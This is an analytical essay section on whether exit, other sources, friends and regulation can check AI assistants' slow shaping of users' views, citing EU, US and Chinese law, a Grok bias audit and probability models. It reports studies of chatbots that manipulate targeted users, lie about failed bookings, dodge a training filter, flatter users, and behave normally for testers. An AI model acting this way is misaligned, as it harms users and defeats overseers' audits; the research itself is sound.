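The result of the illustration changes considerably if people use different assistants. Suppose half of them use an assistant with a neutral point of 0.8 and the other half use one with a neutral point of 0, which is equally far from 0.4 in the other direction. If everyone still mixes equally, average opinion stays at 0.4. Users of the first assistant settle at 0.432 and users of the second at 0.368. Each person moves only as far as a lone user would, because friends who use the other assistant cancel the amplification.

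This works only if users of the two assistants talk to each other. If each group keeps to itself, one settles at 0.514 and the other at 0.286. The gap grows from 0.064 to 0.229, although the population average is still 0.4. A poll that reported only the average would show no effect in either case. The groups could separate like this if employers chose assistants for their staff, or if people picked the assistant their political allies recommended.

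The two biases also have to fall on opposite sides of what people already think. Assistants with neutral points of 0.8 and 0.2 would seem to lean in opposite directions, but average opinion would still rise from 0.4 to 0.429 under equal mixing, because the midpoint between the two neutral points is 0.5.

The biases of current models do not seem to cancel out much. Röttger and colleagues compared their three assistants on 29 measures of how readers saw the writers, and no two assistants produced significant distortions in opposite directions on any measure. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested also had similar biases on most topics. Switching assistants, or having friends who use a different one, would therefore give less protection than one might expect from the number of AI companies.

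ChatGPT's voting advice leans slightly toward each user's own party. If its editing did too, personalization could create opposing biases within a single product. These biases could again cancel out only if the two sides kept talking to each other.

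## Regulation as a check

Leaving an assistant, reading a newspaper and asking a friend all require the user to do something. Regulation doesn't. An official can order a provider to test how its assistant edits political messages, even if no user has noticed anything wrong. Regulation is therefore the most natural check on shaping that people cannot see for themselves. To limit shaping, it needs five things:

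- Definition: the law has to describe the harm in a way that covers shaping.
- Evidence: officials or outside researchers have to see what the system does and how its users change.
- Power: someone has to be able to make the provider change the system.
- Speed: they have to act before the change in users becomes hard to reverse.
- Independence: the provider must not control the regulator, and the regulator's view of the problem must not come mainly from the AI it regulates.

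### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Guidelines from the European Commission set out four conditions, and a case has to meet all of them:

1. A company sells, supplies or uses the AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
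3. The techniques are meant to distort people's behavior, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That behavior causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts a plausible causal link between the technique, the behavior and the harm as a fifth condition.

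The ban does not require bad intent. The guidelines mention systems that learn to manipulate because manipulation earns good ratings during training on human feedback. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits. That chatbot would probably meet every condition of the ban if a company released it.

Slight, widespread influence is much harder to fit under the ban. Suppose a voter in Munich gets answers that lean toward their own party, as the Texan did. A lawyer could call this misdirection, which the guidelines list as a possible subliminal technique, because the answers draw attention to some facts and away from others. But the provider could reply that the lean was incidental, and the guidelines excuse incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. The voter would probably have chosen the same party anyway,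 and voting for it is hard to describe as significant harm. The ban also covers harm to groups, but a lawyer who argued that the slant harmed the whole electorate might have to show that it changed the election result.

Under the guidelines, authorities should also interpret the ban narrowly because it carries the act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the guidelines treat companion systems designed to be more engaging as unlikely to cause significant harm if they use no manipulative or deceptive practices. This is a sensible way to avoid banning ordinary products, but it leaves much of the influence that optimizing for engagement could have on users outside the ban.

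Enforcement has started slowly. National authorities share responsibility for it, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) also reports that in August 2026 the EU's AI Office gained the power to demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models, test their models and fine them. The office sent its first requests for information on August 24 and opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

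The first test of the EU's AI rules, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), concerns hacking rather than manipulation. The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked other companies, and lawyers dispute how far the act reaches (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Hacking is a reasonable priority. It is also easier to discover than manipulation because the victim can complain, whereas neither users nor the company can report a slant that nobody has noticed. Even so, after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, a member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

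### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is better suited to addressing slow, population-wide change because it does not require a harmed individual. The largest platforms and search engines must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including negative effects on elections, fundamental rights and users' mental well-being. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*.

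It is unsettled how much of ChatGPT is subject to the DSA's duties for large services. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put its search users in the EU at 159.1 million, well above the threshold of 45 million monthly users, but point out that many conversations involve no search. They think the chat function might count as a "related system" that OpenAI also has to assess. If it doesn't, the duties will apply when a user looks up a candidate's record but perhaps not when the same user asks whether their sister is being unfair. Assistants below this threshold are exempt from these duties.

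The most useful part of the designation may be that approved researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. With data on what a large sample of users saw over several months, researchers could look for gradual changes in the answers, but they would still need surveys or experiments to learn whether the users changed too.

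Regulation's main weakness is that it is slow. Vermeulen and Lemoine proposed this designation in 2023, the Commission has treated ChatGPT as an ordinary search engine since 2024, and the stricter duties begin in 2027. OpenAI released and retired several models in that time. A duty to test every new version can still work when models change this quickly, but an investigation of one version may end after its users have moved to another.

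The EU's Digital Markets Act deals with competition and does not regulate what assistants tell people. It imposes duties on companies it designates as "gatekeepers", and rules on data portability could make it easier to switch assistants. Its list of covered services does not include generative AI as such. But it does include search engines, so Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT could eventually qualify, though the test is harder than the one it has just passed. In *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) argue that US regulators could require AI companies to offer data portability. They also say that Congress failed for a decade to pass a comprehensive privacy law, leaving most regulation of social media to the states.

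### Companion chatbots in California and China

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so a general assistant that remembers its users may well be covered. Operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide, and must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

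None of these duties prohibits an assistant from shaping its users, for example by spending a year convincing an adult that their friends are untrustworthy. An earlier version of the bill would have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, and required regular independent audits with public summaries, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. The final law has neither requirement. Audits could have supplied some of the evidence that regulators lack. Instead, operators must report their crisis referrals and suicide protocols each year, starting in July 2027.

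Federal action has been slower still. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

China's rules on human-like AI, in force since July 15, 2026, come closest to treating the shaping of users as a harm. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not cater to users so much that they become dependent or their real relationships suffer. They also may not manipulate users emotionally to push them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, or design a service to replace real social contact. Providers must let users leave easily, which would rule out the companions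 that beg users not to delete them. These protections apply to adults as well as children.

But the rules cover only services that provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude question-answering tools and work assistants, so they don't apply when one of those tools gives slanted answers about politics or health. A writing assistant that gradually becomes someone's confidant is a borderline case. Providers must file a safety assessment before launch, but Just Security notes that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence.

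The rules affected products immediately. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would withdraw user-created personas from Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest AI apps (Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). Some people had about ten days to part with companions modeled on dead relatives. ByteDance directed its users to Maoxiang, another of its apps built around such personas, and smaller apps kept running, so some of the dependence may have moved to those apps.

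China's largest fine under these rules is about $30,000, which is trivial for ByteDance. Chinese regulators can also stop a service, and the companies acted before the rules took effect. European fines are far larger but have not yet produced a comparable change in assistants. The size of the fine seems to matter less than whether a provider expects the regulator to use its powers.

### The audit of Grok on X

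Outsiders can sometimes find a bias that no regulator has looked for. On X, a button labeled "Explain this post" asks Grok for three short points of context about a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this feature on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. They gave Grok each post five times with X's published instructions, then had GPT-5.4 classify the stance of each of the 1,170 resulting claims.

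When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, more than half supported its position and 4% opposed it. In the statistical model, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval of 9 to 38 points.

X's instructions to Grok contain four guidelines on what makes a good answer. Tsirtsis and colleagues removed them one at a time and found that most of the bias came from the one telling Grok to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for boldly unfashionable). This guideline widened the gap in support by 20 points, and the researchers found no statistically significant bias without it.

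The line does not mention abortion, so someone reading the instructions could easily have missed its effect. Researchers who could see only Grok's answers might have measured the bias but could not have traced it to a particular line. To do that, they needed both the instructions and a way to run the model with parts of them removed. X had published the instructions and xAI sells access to Grok, but a company that disliked the result could stop publishing its instructions.

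The audit covered one topic, used posts from 2016, and recreated the feature outside X. It did not test whether the explanations changed readers' minds. GPT-5.4 may have misjudged some claims, but errors it made equally often with and without the guideline would largely cancel out in the comparison. The evidence that the guideline matters is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the bias.

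### Gaps in EU law

Tsirtsis and colleagues think EU law probably does not prohibit biases like this one or those that models introduce when they edit posts. They examine several provisions:

- Makers of general-purpose models have to document their tests and tell developers about the models' limitations. It is unclear whether they have to test for political slant.
- Makers of the most powerful models have to assess systemic risks. Slanted text that is neither false nor illegal probably does not qualify.
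- Systems intended to influence votes count as high-risk, but neither Grok's explanations nor editing tools have that stated purpose. The rules for such systems have also slipped to December 2027.
- Some publishers must label AI-generated text about matters of public interest. Platforms will rarely have to, and text that a human has reviewed is exempt if someone takes editorial responsibility for it.
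- Under the DSA, X has to consider effects on civic discourse and elections. But no one has shown that these biases change votes, and a court might not treat them as a systemic risk.

This reading may be slightly too pessimistic. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for providers to show compliance, lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks. However, it describes this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior, and a bias that nobody planned is hard to call strategic. The DSA's reference to civic discourse does not require a false statement either. Proof of cause and effect is missing there, but the new rights to data could help researchers find it.

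Tsirtsis and colleagues also doubt that the EU will enforce its existing rules. They note that platforms have withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to fund independent data access for researchers, and that X has long been in breach of the DSA. Labels would be a weak substitute, since warning people about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its influence in the experiments described earlier.

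### When the state does the shaping

A government with the power to correct an AI assistant's slant can also impose its own. China's rules for AI companions do both. The article that forbids emotional manipulation also forbids content that violates "socialist core values", and another article requires training data to comply with those values. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the draft rules with laws in New York and California. According to the paper, the US laws treat AI as a neutral tool and leave most choices to users, while China deliberately builds values into AI to protect vulnerable people. China's approach may protect a lonely user from an exploitative company, but it doesn't protect them from the state's political views.

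Some evidence suggests that models already reflect political differences between countries. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl and colleagues asked models to describe many political figures. The moral judgments in the answers differed between English and Chinese prompts, and between Western and non-Western models. These differences do not prove that officials ordered particular answers, because censorship could have the same effect by changing the text models learn from.

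Democratic governments have begun to use their leverage too. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Few people would object to those aims in the abstract, but officials decide what counts as neutral. The order applies only to government purchases, but a provider might adjust the main model it offers the public to avoid maintaining a separate one for the government.

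The US government gained more direct leverage over AI companies in 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. These measures concerned which models companies could release, not how those models answered political questions, but a provider that depends on officials' goodwill to release its next model has a reason to avoid answers that annoy them.

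The objection is serious, but it applies more to some kinds of regulation than others. The state gains direct influence over users if it dictates what assistants say about abortion, for example. It gains much less if it requires providers to publish their instructions and allow independent testing, which would also help outsiders discover a slant that the government had requested. Audits can also be politicized, for instance if officials choose the auditors, so it helps if universities, journalists and critics of the government can run the same tests.

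### Learning about AI from AI

Regulation of AI assistants depends on what voters and officials believe about them, and some of those beliefs may come from assistants. For example, a voter might ask ChatGPT whether a proposed AI law is a good idea. The answer could influence their vote and, through it, the law, which would determine how OpenAI may train the models that later voters consult. OpenAI has a financial interest in the outcome, although the answers could be slanted without anyone at the company wanting it.

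For voters, this circle is weak at present because few of them use chatbots for news or election information. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not test the topic of AI regulation, so their results do not show whether models' answers slant that debate. Repeating their test on AI laws would take few resources, and it would be most informative if it compared each model's answers about its own maker with its answers about rivals.

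Officials may be more exposed to AI's influence. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that policymakers increasingly use AI to research, summarize and draft, and a small team can influence a rule that affects millions of users. Suppose a regulator receives 2,000 public comments on assistants that remember their users, and its staff read only an AI summary. If 5% of the comments describe a harm that the summary leaves out, the staff will not know to look for it. But if someone also spends a few hours reading 60 comments chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one that mentions the harm is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

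Auditors face a similar problem when they use AI models as judges, as both the Grok audit and the study of ChatGPT's voting advice did. If all the leading models shared a bias, an AI judge might score a slanted answer as neutral, so people need to check a sample of the judgments.

Pew found that 67% of Americans doubt the US government will regulate AI effectively. This offers some reassurance, since assistants have evidently not persuaded most people that regulators have the matter in hand. But the figure measures distrust of the government rather than of AI, and it doesn't show that the public will press for regulation that could limit AI's influence on its users. Some of the doubters may demand stronger rules, while others may conclude that rules are pointless, which would suit a provider hoping to avoid them.

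## Whether the checks would fail together

None of the four checks is reliable by itself, but a defender of the reply can say that a user loses all protection only if every check fails. This is a good answer if the checks fail independently. If each check misses a harmful drift in a user's views 30% of the time, four independent checks would all miss it about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴).

Safeguards often do not fail independently. In 2011 a single tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once because they depend on the same thing. Suppose a shared cause has a 20% chance of disabling all four checks, and they otherwise work as before. The chance that all four miss the drift is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3⁴, or about 21%, roughly 25 times the chance without a shared cause.

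Testing the checks one at a time would not reveal a shared cause of failure. Suppose each of the four checks misses the drift 30% of the time. If they fail independently, all four miss it together 0.8% of the time. If a shared cause accounts for 20 of those 30 percentage points, that rises to about 20%, even though each check still has the same 30% failure rate.

Adding more safeguards of the same kind would also help very little. A fifth check that was vulnerable to the shared cause would lower the 20.6% only to 20.2%, whereas one that was not vulnerable would lower it to about 6%. All these figures are invented, but they show why it matters so much whether the real checks share a weakness.

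### A user who senses that something is wrong

Users usually sense that something is wrong before they leave an AI, check other sources, ask friends or demand regulation. The Texan would have little reason to do any of these unless an answer about the Senate race seemed wrong. Shaping can change what seems wrong. Someone who has accepted a slanted account of the race will judge the next answer against it, and that answer will seem fine.

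The conversations with Claude that Sharma and colleagues studied contain some evidence of this. When Claude's answers could have distorted a user's beliefs, users mostly sought its agreement and built on it, and rarely tested those beliefs against anything else. Conversations in which a user appeared to have adopted a false belief were more likely than usual to get a thumbs-up, and most of these users showed no regret. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values were less likely than usual to get one. People seem to notice a message that went badly more easily than a false belief.

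In the worst conversations, Claude confirmed some users' suspicions that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were conspiring against them. Other users came to believe they had a special cosmic role, and some cited agreement from other AI systems as further proof. A person with such beliefs may distrust the family and officials who might have corrected them, and take a second assistant's agreement as confirmation. Some of these users probably held such beliefs before using Claude, so it may have strengthened the beliefs without causing them.

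Each check can also work without anyone being suspicious, however:

| Check | Starts with suspicion | Works without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Leaving because the answers seem wrong | Using two assistants out of habit |
| Competing sources | Looking up a doubtful claim | Reading a newspaper every morning |
| Friends and family | Asking for a second opinion | A friend who brings up the subject unprompted |
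| Regulation | Voters who complain and demand action | Audits that take place on a schedule |

The checks come closest to being independent in the right-hand column. Looking up even a few answers at random helps, whereas a user who looks up only answers that seem wrong may never find a seriously misleading one. If a user gets 1,000 answers a year, 2% of them seriously misleading, and looks up a random 5% however convincing they seem, the chance of looking up at least one misleading answer is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%.

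But convenience could also weaken the checks in the right-hand column. People have less need for the morning newspaper when they have a good summary, and less need to call a friend when an assistant is always available. The friend's views may also have shifted, as in the "invisible neighbor" model, and the auditor may be using AI to read the evidence. So far, surveys show people adding chatbots to their other news sources and keeping their friends, which suggests most of these habits survive.

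### The trust trap

A user can remain satisfied with an assistant while both of them lose touch with the world. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of how this could happen. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, represented people's values as positions in a space and followed three of them:

- V, the user's current values;
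- M, the assistant's picture of those values, which it learns from the user's past;
- E, the values that would best suit present circumstances.

The probability that the user relies on the assistant is

P = exp(−γd²)

where d is the gap between V and M, and γ is how much a mismatch puts the user off. If γ is 1, P is 0.37 when the gap is 1 and 0.99 when the gap is 0.1. The formula does not contain E at all. A user and an assistant who are 0.1 apart will stay together 99% of the time whether they are both right about the world or both badly wrong. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Their own simulations normally set γ to 5, which makes users much less tolerant of a large gap, but P is still 0.95 when the gap is 0.1.

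Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides the gap. The researchers represent this by multiplying γ by 1 − s, where s measures sycophancy. When γ is 1, a gap of 1 cuts use (P) to 0.37 without sycophancy, but only to about 0.90 when s is 0.9.

A little algebra shows how far behind a user can fall without noticing. Suppose circumstances change at a steady speed v. At each step the assistant closes a fraction λ of its gap to the user. The user moves a fraction α of the way toward the assistant and a fraction w of the way toward what circumstances require. After a while all three move at speed v. The assistant can keep up only if λ(V − M) = v, so

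V − M = v/λ

The user is learning from the world but the assistant holds them back, so w(E − V) − α(V − M) = v, which gives

E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ)

The model's default settings are 0.1 for λ, 0.05 for w and 0.002 for the speed of change. A user whose assistant exerts no pull trails circumstances by 0.04. This error rises to 0.08 at the default pull of 0.1, and to 0.24, six times as much as with no pull, at a pull of 0.5. The gap between user and assistant, the only signal that might lead the user to leave, is 0.02 in every case, so the user keeps relying on the assistant more than 99% of the time.

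The trap follows from the formula for P, so it is an assumption of the model rather than a finding about people. Real users leave assistants that give them bad results. In the model, the assistant pulls equally hard however much people use it, so the model cannot show how much leaving would help. The modeled assistant also only holds users to their own past values, whereas people more often worry that assistants will push users toward a provider's opinions or toward tastes that are easier to satisfy. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such an anchor could even protect people when society is changing for the worse.

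"Trap" may also be too strong a word, because in the simpler equations users do catch up once circumstances stop changing. At the default settings, the remaining gap eventually halves about every 14 steps with no pull, every 32 steps with a pull of 0.1, and every 89 steps with a pull of 0.5. In one simulation of a sudden change in circumstances, though, users with a strong pull remained far behind and kept using their assistants, while users with a weak pull recovered quickly. The assistant slows recovery, which matters most if the next change arrives before users have recovered from the last one.

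In these results, learning from the world and social influence both offset the assistant's pull. Doubling w, the speed of learning from the world, halves how far the user lags behind circumstances. At the default pull, a user who learned twice as fast would therefore lag no further behind than one whose assistant had no pull. But at any speed of learning, users did badly once the pull passed a certain level.

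When people's values also varied at random, simulated users with no influence from friends did poorly. With more social influence, they followed their circumstances more closely, because one person's random errors cancelled another's. But averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. If every user's assistant holds them back by 0.08, their friends are on average 0.08 behind too, and talking to them doesn't correct the error. Very strong social influence also did harm, because it pulled communities with different needs toward a single average that suited neither.

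### Whether training gives a system reason to weaken the checks

In the cases discussed so far, the assistant weakens the checks by accident. Training on feedback might also reward a system for weakening them. Whether training does reward this, whether a system could learn to do it, and whether anyone has observed it are separate questions.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) explains how a system can be rewarded for changing its users without anyone intending it. Suppose a provider scores a news recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better, but also by making its users more predictable or driving away those who are hard to predict, so it has an incentive to change its users. The incentive is hidden if the learning method cannot detect the gain from changing users, for instance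 because it uses only the current click, and revealed if the method can. Even when the incentive is revealed, the system may be too weak to exploit it.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which one choice paid more now and the other paid more on the next turn. They set the learners to maximize only immediate reward, and ordinary learners chose the option that paid more now. They then added a second layer of training that ran many learners at once and kept replacing the worst performers with copies of the best. Many learners began giving up present reward for future reward, although the researchers had not changed the reward. In a simple simulation of news recommendation, the extra layer made users' interests drift faster and further, but only with recommenders that had become fairly accurate. Rotating learners between copies of the game, so that none could benefit from its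 own earlier choices, prevented the effect there, but the same method did not work well for the recommender.

A provider could thus reveal a hidden incentive just by upgrading its training method, and the product's good record under the old method would be weak evidence of how it will behave under the new one. Exit might not help either if the system scores better after its most difficult users leave.

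Carroll and colleagues simulated how much engagement a recommender can gain by changing its users' tastes. A recommender that maximized long-run engagement scored 7.49, compared with 5.71 for a short-sighted one. But when they judged the same recommendations by users' initial tastes, the long-run recommender scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. Users of the long-run recommender were happily consuming things they would originally have found worthless. Penalizing this recommender for shifting preferences raised its score by initial tastes to 6.21 but cut engagement to 5.28, about 30% below the unpenalized system. Few companies would give up that much engagement voluntarily. However, the researchers designed the simulation so that changing users' tastes would increase engagement.

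Both simulations support the idea of an incentive to change users, but neither included friends, newspapers or regulators, so an incentive to weaken these checks is a further inference. If a friend's objection tends to lower a user's ratings of a system, the system would score better by making the objection less likely or less convincing. To learn to do this deliberately, it would need a training signal that covered days or weeks. Williams and colleagues mostly trained their models on one or two exchanges. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable and produced no more harmful behavior than it had with one or two.

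A check can weaken without such a long-term signal. If an AI tells a user that their sister is being unreasonable, the user may immediately give the response a thumbs-up, and the response also makes the sister less believable the next time she disagrees. This can happen even if no part of the system represents the sister as an obstacle.

The evidence from a real training process is mixed. Many developers train assistants with a preference model, an AI model that scores possible answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, such as requests to be told what to do. Selecting the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not much change how often the answers were disempowering. Users' thumbs-up ratings, however, favored disempowering conversations. A provider that relied more heavily on those ratings would probably create a stronger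 incentive for disempowering answers.

### What a system can learn to do

The best evidence on capability comes from an experiment in which a model learned to encourage harmful habits only in the 2% of simulated users who would reward it for doing so. Such targeting could defeat several checks at once, even if the user's judgment were intact. Most users would have no reason to leave. A journalist testing the assistant, or a friend asking it the same question, would get ordinary advice, and an official running a standard test would see ordinary scores. Targeting is therefore a second possible common cause of failure, and even people who check their sources diligently could miss it.

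Williams and colleagues found two obvious remedies unreliable. Adding examples of safe behavior to the training data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy-style chats, even when those examples made up to three quarters of the data, but it did improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

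These models were small by today's standards and learned from simulated users, so the results do not show that any company's assistant has learned to do this.

### What conversations with Claude show

For observed behavior, the study of Claude is the largest source, covering one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which has an interest in the results but also has access that outsiders lack. Another Claude model rated the conversations and was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time. It found:

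- severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations;
- signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%;
- signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%;
- moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health, and under 1% of those on software.

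At the second of these rates, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 48,000 a day in which a user adopted a distorted belief. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers could count only what users revealed in a single conversation. User ratings of conversations suggest that the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025, though more vulnerable people may simply have started leaving ratings.

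The study found that in conversations showing moderate or severe reliance on Claude, about a quarter of users had no working support from other people. Their friends, relatives or therapists were absent or estranged, or the users had rejected them. Most of the others had some support but used Claude to fill the gaps.

The checks can fail together for some users even if no single event disables them all. Suppose each of the four checks misses a harmful drift 90% of the time for a tenth of users and about 23% of the time for everyone else, which averages to 30%. If the checks fail independently for any given user, all four fail together 6.8% of the time, and 96% of those failures fall on the tenth with the higher miss rate. If every user faced the 30% rate, all four would fail together only 0.8% of the time. A survey of the average user would therefore make the checks look much more reliable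 than they are for the people who most need them.

This doesn't show that Claude was trying to isolate anyone. Some of the most dependent users were avoiding other kinds of help even though Claude had recommended that help. On present evidence, real assistants sometimes weaken the checks as a side effect of agreeing with people, and nobody has found one doing so as a strategy.

### Reasons to doubt a joint failure

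People can learn about an assistant from what happens outside it. Someone who is told that a shop is open and finds it closed learns that the assistant can be wrong, even if they had no suspicions beforehand. The study of Claude describes about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached. These cases were selected because the users seemed to have acted against their own values. Many immediately regretted sending the messages, which often led to rejection or a worse conflict.

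Experience corrects some false beliefs much better than others. Some of the users who had adopted false beliefs lost money, damaged relationships or got into legal trouble, and most of them still held those beliefs afterward. A person who accuses their sister of manipulation may take her anger as confirmation. The Texan will never find out how the losing Senate candidate would have voted. Learning from experience also works better when circumstances change slowly. In the DeepMind model, a user falls twice as far behind when circumstances change twice as fast.

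Checks can also substitute for one another. A voter who has stopped reading newspapers may have a friend who still reads them, and Li and colleagues point out that a later intervention can correct an earlier mistake. If one of four independent checks disappears, the chance that all the remaining checks miss a drift rises from 0.8% to 2.7%, which is still low. If two disappear, it rises to 9%. This reply depends less on slow change than the others do because existing substitutes can take over immediately, although new ones, such as new friendships or newspapers, take time to establish.

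Users can substitute for one another, which is probably the best answer to the argument that a shared cause would make the checks fail together. Suppose 10,000 people receive the same slanted answer and each has one chance in 1,000 of noticing and reporting it. If they notice independently, somebody almost certainly will report it, even if most people notice nothing. This works well for a bias that affects everyone, but badly for advice that only one person sees, such as advice about their marriage. Whoever notices also has to convince others, who may like the assistant and see nothing wrong with it.

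Providers also have reputations to lose. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and Anthropic's researchers published critical findings about their own company's product. But harm damages a provider's reputation only when outsiders can attribute it, which Li and colleagues point out is difficult when, for example, a user becomes more isolated while using an assistant. This check is weaker against slow change, because users can screenshot a sudden burst of flattery but not a gradual loss of confidence in their friends.

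The remaining reply is that societies adapt. People learned to recognize spam and discount advertising, and schools, professions and courts can develop new habits for AI. This reply depends more than the others on AI mediation spreading slowly enough for institutions to keep up. The share of US adults who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose by two thirds in a year, while Europe's stricter duties for ChatGPT will take effect more than four years after its launch.

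Institutions also respond to the public. Tomašev and colleagues extended their model so that circumstances partly follow people's current values. If institutions respond to the public as fast as individuals learn from the world, society changes at half the speed that outside events would otherwise produce. With the default pull from assistants, it changes at a third of that speed, and with a pull of 0.5, at a seventh. This result depends on the assumption that assistants know only their users' past. A real assistant can also explain a new law or medical finding the day it appears, which would speed up learning and could outweigh the slowdown. Whether it does will depend partly on how often users accept explanations that contradict what they already think, and on whether providers keep training assistants to offer them when users rate agreement more highly.
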